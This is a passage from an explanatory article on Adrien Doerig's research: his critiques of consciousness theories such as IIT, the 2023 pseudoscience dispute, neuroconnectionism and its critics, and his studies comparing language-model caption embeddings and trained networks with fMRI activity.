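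The small network argument, from a 2007 paper by Herzog and two colleagues, is that many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. For example, a network of two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent core has a global workspace in its simplest form. Defenders who deny that this network is conscious must add a condition, which may matter more than the original theory. Those who accept that it is conscious, as IIT's defenders do for two connected neurons, have no clear cases against which to check their theory. They must also explain why a brain with billions of such subsystems seems to have only one consciousness.

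The last criterion matters most for animals and machines. A theory that links consciousness to loops between the thalamus and the cortex cannot be used to judge whether an animal without a thalamus is conscious, let alone a computer. Doerig and colleagues compare this to explaining Microsoft Word by describing one computer that runs it. Even an accurate description would not show which other machines could run the program. Defenders of such a theory must therefore say what the thalamus contributes and how to recognise that contribution elsewhere. IIT does best on this criterion because Φ in principle gives a precise answer for any system.

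The criteria are hard to meet together, because a precise mechanism is usually simple enough for a tiny network to implement, while a vague one gives no clear predictions about other systems. Higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in it, can face either problem. If a "thought" is any second stage of processing, simple two-stage programs count as conscious, but if it means human thinking, the theory provides no way to tell what else could have it.

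Doerig and colleagues describe the classification as their own interpretation and do not want researchers to discard theories that fail a criterion. Usher and colleagues object to the programme and would test theories only on humans for now. That restriction would avoid many artificial counterexamples, but Kleiner and Hoel point out that it would also make the behaviour of other animals irrelevant. If an animal acted as if in pain and a theory predicted no pain, researchers would have to accept the theory's prediction.

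Doerig has since criticised a newer functional proposal. Stephen Fleming and Doerig's former co-author Matthias Michel link consciousness to abilities such as planning with an internal model and telling perception from imagination. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig reply that these functions could operate without consciousness. They add that current theories in general rely on too few factors to explain too much. So although Doerig favours functional explanations, he does not think any function proposed so far is enough.

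### The dispute over calling IIT unscientific

The argument about IIT became much more public in September 2023, when researchers posted an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. The letter had 124 signatories, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. The signatories were reacting to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory after a large experiment. In a passage quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), they warned that public acceptance of IIT could affect the treatment of coma patients, the regulation of AI and debates about abortion.

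Many researchers objected, including some who have doubts about IIT. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted by ScienceAlert, agreed that the theory has many problems but called the label disproportionate and poorly argued. Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi, disputed the letter point by point in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective.

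The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, when the letter's supporters, under the collective name IIT-Concerned, set out their case in more detail in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025). Adrien Doerig, Ian Charest and Herzog are among the paper's authors. Doerig's authorship does not settle whether he was one of the 124 people who signed the letter in 2023.

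Tononi and colleagues published a defence in the same journal. The New York Times (2025) quotes their complaint that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, also assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field in the dispute.

Albantakis distinguishes "weak" IIT, the search for signs of integrated information that accompany consciousness in people, from "strong" IIT, the claim that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure in any system. Researchers can test the weak version in the usual ways. The unfolding argument is directed at the strong version, and in the 2019 paper Doerig and his colleagues even credit IIT and recurrent processing theory with advancing the field through their precise predictions. On its own, the argument does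 not justify calling IIT pseudoscience. If Kleiner and Hoel are right, it also gives little reason to single IIT out, since most rival theories face a similar problem.

### What follows for machines?

Doerig's published arguments concern machine consciousness only indirectly. According to IIT and recurrent processing theory, a purely feedforward machine is unconscious however it behaves. The unfolding argument implies that no experiment could establish this, but it doesn't imply that such a machine would be conscious. To decide whether it is, researchers would need to know which functions matter for consciousness, and in the 2020 paper Doerig and his co-authors found no theory that met all their criteria.

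They did suggest that consciousness might be part of the solution to some computational problem that information-processing systems face and that nobody has yet identified. That would leave room for conscious machines in principle, but they offered the idea only as a "maybe". Freie Universität Berlin's January 2026 profile of Doerig includes a remark that language models lack awareness, but it isn't a quotation from him, so it is not good evidence of his view.

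## How has he used neural networks to study the brain since leaving Lausanne?

In Lausanne, Doerig mainly used neural networks to test which kinds of model can reproduce crowding. Since then he has compared networks with brain scans and helped defend that approach against critics who think the networks are poor models of human vision.

### Neuroconnectionism

Doerig and ten colleagues set out the reasoning behind this work in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, which *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroconnectionism is their name for using artificial neural networks to state and test hypotheses about how brains compute. Anyone who builds such a network has to make four choices, and each corresponds to a question about the brain:

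- The architecture, meaning which units can connect, corresponds to the structure a brain has before it learns.
- The training data correspond to experience.
- The objective, meaning what the training rewards, may explain why a brain region responds to some things and not others.
- The learning rule corresponds to the way the brain adjusts its connections.

A researcher can change one of these, train the network again and check whether it now matches brain activity or behaviour better.

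The obvious objection is that networks often behave in ways that people do not. For example, small changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify an object that people still recognise easily. Doerig and his co-authors accept such findings but deny that they refute the whole approach. They draw on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who divided a research programme into a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a "belt" of hypotheses that they do. The logic is that a theory T predicts an observation O only together with auxiliary assumptions A:

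if T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ, then O

If O is false, at least one item on the left is wrong, but the result does not show which. When planets strayed from the paths Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. They gave up the laws only later, after they had accumulated other anomalies that no such adjustment could fix.

The core of neuroconnectionism is the assumption that neural networks are the best way to understand brain computation. A claim such as "convolutional networks are good models of human vision" belongs to the belt. On this view, a programme deserves support while it is progressive, meaning it keeps generating new predictions and some of them come true.

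This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would abandon all networks because one failed, but it makes the programme's core very hard to challenge. The paper counts most network models that can test a hypothesis about the brain as neuroconnectionist, and the people judging whether the programme is progressive are largely its own members. The paper does report an unwelcome trend. In 2014, networks that were better at engineering tasks also predicted brain activity better, but this no longer holds for more recent networks.

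Doerig and his former Lausanne colleagues had already pointed to another difficulty in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021). They argued that researchers often do not know which human functions a network should reproduce. It is unclear, for instance, whether a good model has to be fooled by visual illusions. Unless researchers know which functions a model should reproduce, they cannot say what would falsify it.

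### The criticism by Bowers and colleagues

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed criticism of the approach in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They object mainly to how researchers evaluate networks. In a typical study, researchers show a network and a person or monkey the same large set of photographs, then score how well the network predicts the person's or monkey's responses. The objects in these photographs differ in shape, colour, texture and many other ways at once, so a network that relies on texture could score well at predicting a brain that relies on shape.

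Psychologists usually separate such possibilities with controlled experiments, for example by comparing how well people recognise photographs and line drawings of the same objects. Bowers and colleagues point out that Brain-Score, a widely used set of benchmarks, includes data from a study that made this comparison, but averages over the conditions and so loses the information about how they differ. They conclude that networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

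Doerig co-wrote the reply *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) with 14 others. They agree that an ideal model should explain designed laboratory experiments as well as responses to natural images. They argue that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make a testable prediction for any image. They treat the failure of a particular network as a reason to build a better one.

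The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both expect networks to have a role in modelling vision and want psychological experiments to guide them. Bowers and colleagues seem right that a high prediction score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Doerig's own crowding research supports them, because a controlled experiment exposed AlexNet's failure. But that is a reason to test networks differently, which Golan and colleagues also want. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, presents a newer version of the criticism, arguing that many reported similarities come from tests that would not have revealed a difference if there had been one.

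### Comparing captions with brain activity

Doerig's largest test of this kind of hypothesis is a study using language models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. Earlier neural network models of vision mostly learned to name objects. Doerig and colleagues asked whether the visual system also represents how objects relate to one another and to their surroundings, and whether they could use language models to measure this.

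The eight participants lay in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a magnetic field more than twice as strong as most hospital scanners. Over 30 to 40 sessions, each participant saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times, and reported whether they had seen each one before. The photographs came from COCO, a public collection in which each image has short captions by five people.

The team passed these captions, but not the photographs, through a language model called MPNet, which turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of each photograph's five captions.

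An embedding and a brain scan are hard to compare directly, because no number in the first corresponds to any particular voxel in the second. Representational similarity analysis gets round this by comparing relationships between scenes. Take three scenes: a dog on a beach, a child on a beach and a plate of spaghetti. For each pair, a researcher calculates

dissimilarity = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the lists for the two scenes. The researcher does this once with the embeddings and once with the activity of a group of voxels. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

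| Pair of scenes | Caption embeddings | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on beach, child on beach | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Dog on beach, spaghetti | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Child on beach, spaghetti | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In both columns, the two beach scenes are close together and the spaghetti is far from either. The last step is to correlate the columns, which here gives 0.98. A high value means that scenes with similar captions also tend to evoke similar blood-oxygen signals in the brain region.

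Doerig and colleagues did this with 100 photographs (4,950 pairs) at a time and averaged the results over many batches. They repeated the analysis for a small sphere of voxels centred on each point in the brain. The embeddings matched activity across a wide network of higher visual areas.

A second method gave a similar map. The team fitted a linear model to predict each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, then tested it on 515 photographs not used in the fitting. Because the model needs only a sentence, the researchers could also predict activity for scenes that nobody had been shown. They wrote five sentences about people, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and five about places. The predictions for the two sets differed in regions already known to respond more strongly to faces and bodies or to places. This is a useful check, although the team had no strict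 method for choosing the sentences.

### Decoding captions from the brain

The researchers then reversed the procedure, fitting a linear model to predict the caption's embedding from activity in the visual areas. To turn the predicted embedding into words, they compared it with the embeddings of 3.1 million captions from a separate collection and chose the closest caption.

The decoder therefore picks an existing sentence rather than composing one. Its best choices described the photographs well, and the paper also shows lower-scoring ones. The team compared the scores with how closely the five human captions for the same photograph agreed, since two people rarely describe a scene in the same words.

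Doerig is cautious about calling this mind reading. He told Freie Universität Berlin that decoding could eventually help people with paralysis to communicate, but that the amount of data it needs is "rather impractical". He expects thoughts to be harder to decode than the movement signals that control artificial limbs, because brain activity related to language is more widely distributed. He has also said that an uncooperative participant can easily ruin the measurement. The study decoded what people were looking at, which is much easier than decoding private thought.

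### What in the captions produces the match?

A caption of a beach scene contains the word "dog", so the match might come from a simple list of objects. To check, Doerig and colleagues compared the full captions with several reduced versions:

- a checklist of which object categories are present
- embeddings of the category names, from MPNet and from two older models that represent single words
- MPNet embeddings of only the nouns or only the verbs in the captions
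- the average of separate embeddings for every word in the captions

In the higher visual areas, the full captions matched brain activity significantly better than all of these. The last comparison matters most because both versions contain the same words. The match was better when MPNet processed the words together, so it seems to depend partly on how they combine.

Word order adds very little, however. When the researchers scrambled the captions, the resulting embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched brain activity about equally well. The researchers suggest that MPNet may work out the meaning of a simple scrambled caption, since "road a dirt car driving is a on" has few possible meanings.

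*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, a 2026 study by another team, puts more weight on individual words. It compared successive layers of language models with brain activity. The match was already present in the first layer, before the model had done much to combine the words, and its size there almost perfectly predicted the level it eventually reached (r = 0.97). The study concludes that much of the match comes from something close to a "bag of concepts". The match still rose in later layers, which is consistent with the 2025 result, but the findings suggest that context contributes less than the 2025 paper's emphasis on "complex information" implies.

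### Networks trained on language

If the visual system turns images into something like caption embeddings, a network trained to do the same should resemble it. The team trained ten-layer recurrent networks to predict the embedding of a photograph's captions from the photograph itself. They used about 48,000 COCO images, none of which the participants had seen in the scanner.

For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same images to predict object categories instead. The caption-trained networks matched activity in higher visual areas significantly better, and the result held when the researchers used ResNet50, a standard feedforward network. The caption-trained networks apparently learned categories too, since the researchers could read object categories from them about as well as from the category-trained networks. They could read caption embeddings less well from the category-trained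 networks than from the caption-trained ones.

The caption-trained networks also matched the brain better than the caption embeddings did, probably because they start from the image and so retain visual details that no caption mentions, such as an object's position.

The team also tested 13 existing models, which had learned from between one million and several hundred million images. The new networks did significantly better than all of them in all three brain regions, except for one model in one region. The new networks' small number of training images is less impressive because MPNet had learned from a huge amount of text. Doerig and colleagues leave open whether to count that text.

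### What the match does not show

In a 2025 Freie Universität Berlin press release, *"Nature Machine Intelligence" Study*, Doerig said that "human visual representations mirror how modern language models represent meaning". The paper is more careful and does not conclude that vision has grammar or that caption embeddings capture everything in the brain's response. The match also does not require a brain that has language, since Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models predict visual activity in macaques too. A plausible explanation is that text and vision reflect the same regularities in the world, such as boats usually being on water.

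It is also uncertain whether the brain does this automatically. In the 2022 preprint, which used a different language model and fewer controls, Doerig and colleagues argued that it does, because the participants' task did not involve describing anything. They are less confident in the published version. Participants may have silently captioned the thousands of photographs to remember them, which would favour a model built from captions. Only an experiment with a different task could settle this.

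The objection by Bowers and colleagues also applies here. They argue that a study that only scores predictions does not show which features of the images produce the better score, even when two networks differ in a single respect. Doerig's team varied the captions and the training objective, which makes the study much more informative than a simple ranking of models, but they did not vary the photographs to test a particular feature.

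The choice of caption also affects how well the brain's responses can be predicted. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) had five AI systems describe 906 of the same photographs and compared their captions with the human ones. The human captions predicted voxel activity worst. They averaged 11 words, while three of the systems wrote about 30 or more and included more visual detail. Even short machine captions did slightly better, perhaps because the human captions, written by online crowdworkers, were less fluent.

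However, Bavaresco and colleagues used one human caption per image. When they averaged all five, as Doerig's team had done, the human captions did about as well as single machine captions. The 2025 result still holds, but part of its success comes from averaging out noise in the captions. The advantage of machine captions was also less consistent in the similarity analysis, where even the best models accounted for less than half of the explainable variation.

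Models tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts also did better than models that predict the next word, such as Llama 3.1. Doerig's team had found no significant differences between language models, but they had tested only sentence encoders. The evidence that language models match the brain is therefore strongest for the models tuned to represent meaning.

### Maps and attention

Two other projects from Doerig's time with Kietzmann concern how the brain's organisation could arise through learning. Zejin Lu led the first, *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, a 2023 preprint that later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every point in an image. The brain has no obvious way to copy connections from one location to another like this, and its neurons form maps in which neighbours tend to respond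 to similar things.

Lu and colleagues gave each unit its own connections, arranged the units on a sheet and encouraged neighbouring units to develop similar connections during training. Smooth maps of edge orientation emerged in the first layer, and clusters of units that responded most strongly to certain categories emerged in the last. People recognise objects better in some parts of the visual field than in others, and the networks reproduced this tendency better than convolutional networks did. The study partly answers Bowers because it tests a network against behaviour as well as brain organisation.

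The second project, which Lotta Piefke led, concerns attention schema theory, one of the 13 theories that Doerig had assessed in 2020. According to the theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues trained an artificial agent to track and catch a ball in a noisy display. The agent had spare memory that it could use in any way. The harder it was for the agent to tell where its attention was, the more it used this memory to keep track of it. The result shows that an attention schema can be useful and can emerge without anyone building it in. The study did not test the theory's further claim about consciousness.

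### Work since 2025

Katerina Simkova led a behavioural follow-up to the language-model study, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026), with Doerig as second author and Charest as last. The researchers asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with 100 captions. Averaged over all participants, the two arrangements correlated at 0.78, but between individuals the correlation was only 0.16.

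The arrangements also predicted the brain activity of the eight people in the scanner, with peak correlations of 0.36 for photographs and 0.35 for captions. The caption arrangements still predicted this activity when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs. Those people could have imagined the scenes, though, and Simkova and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the overlap.

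Victoria Bosch led the work on CorText, a brain-reading system that she, Doerig, Kietzmann and others described in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout* (September 2025). CorText feeds fMRI activity into a language model, so a user can ask questions about what the participant was seeing, whereas the 2025 decoder could only look up a caption. The team also altered the recorded activity, without stimulating a brain, and found that the answers changed in a consistent, graded way.

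In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements* (November 2025), a team led by Sushrut Thorat and including Doerig trained networks without captions. People see a scene through a series of glimpses as their eyes move, and the networks learned to predict the features of the next glimpse from the previous ones. These networks matched activity in higher visual areas better than comparable networks trained on explicit descriptions of meaning. This complicates the interpretation of the earlier study, because if a network can become brain-like by predicting its own visual input, language may be a convenient source of information about scenes but not a necessary one.

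Doerig's newest listed project is "Brain-Aligned Generative Models", which the Foresight Institute dates to 2026. The institute is very likely funding it through a grant, because the entry's labels, "Berlin" and "AI for Neuro", match a site and a subject area of its grant programme, although the entry does not include the word "grant" or a sum of money. Generative models produce new images or text instead of classifying existing ones, and the institute calls generative processes in the brain "a blind spot for neuroscience". The plan is to build generative models that resemble the brain, in the hope that they will be easier to interpret and more efficient. The institute describes the work as under way, but its entry contains no experimental design, timetable or results.
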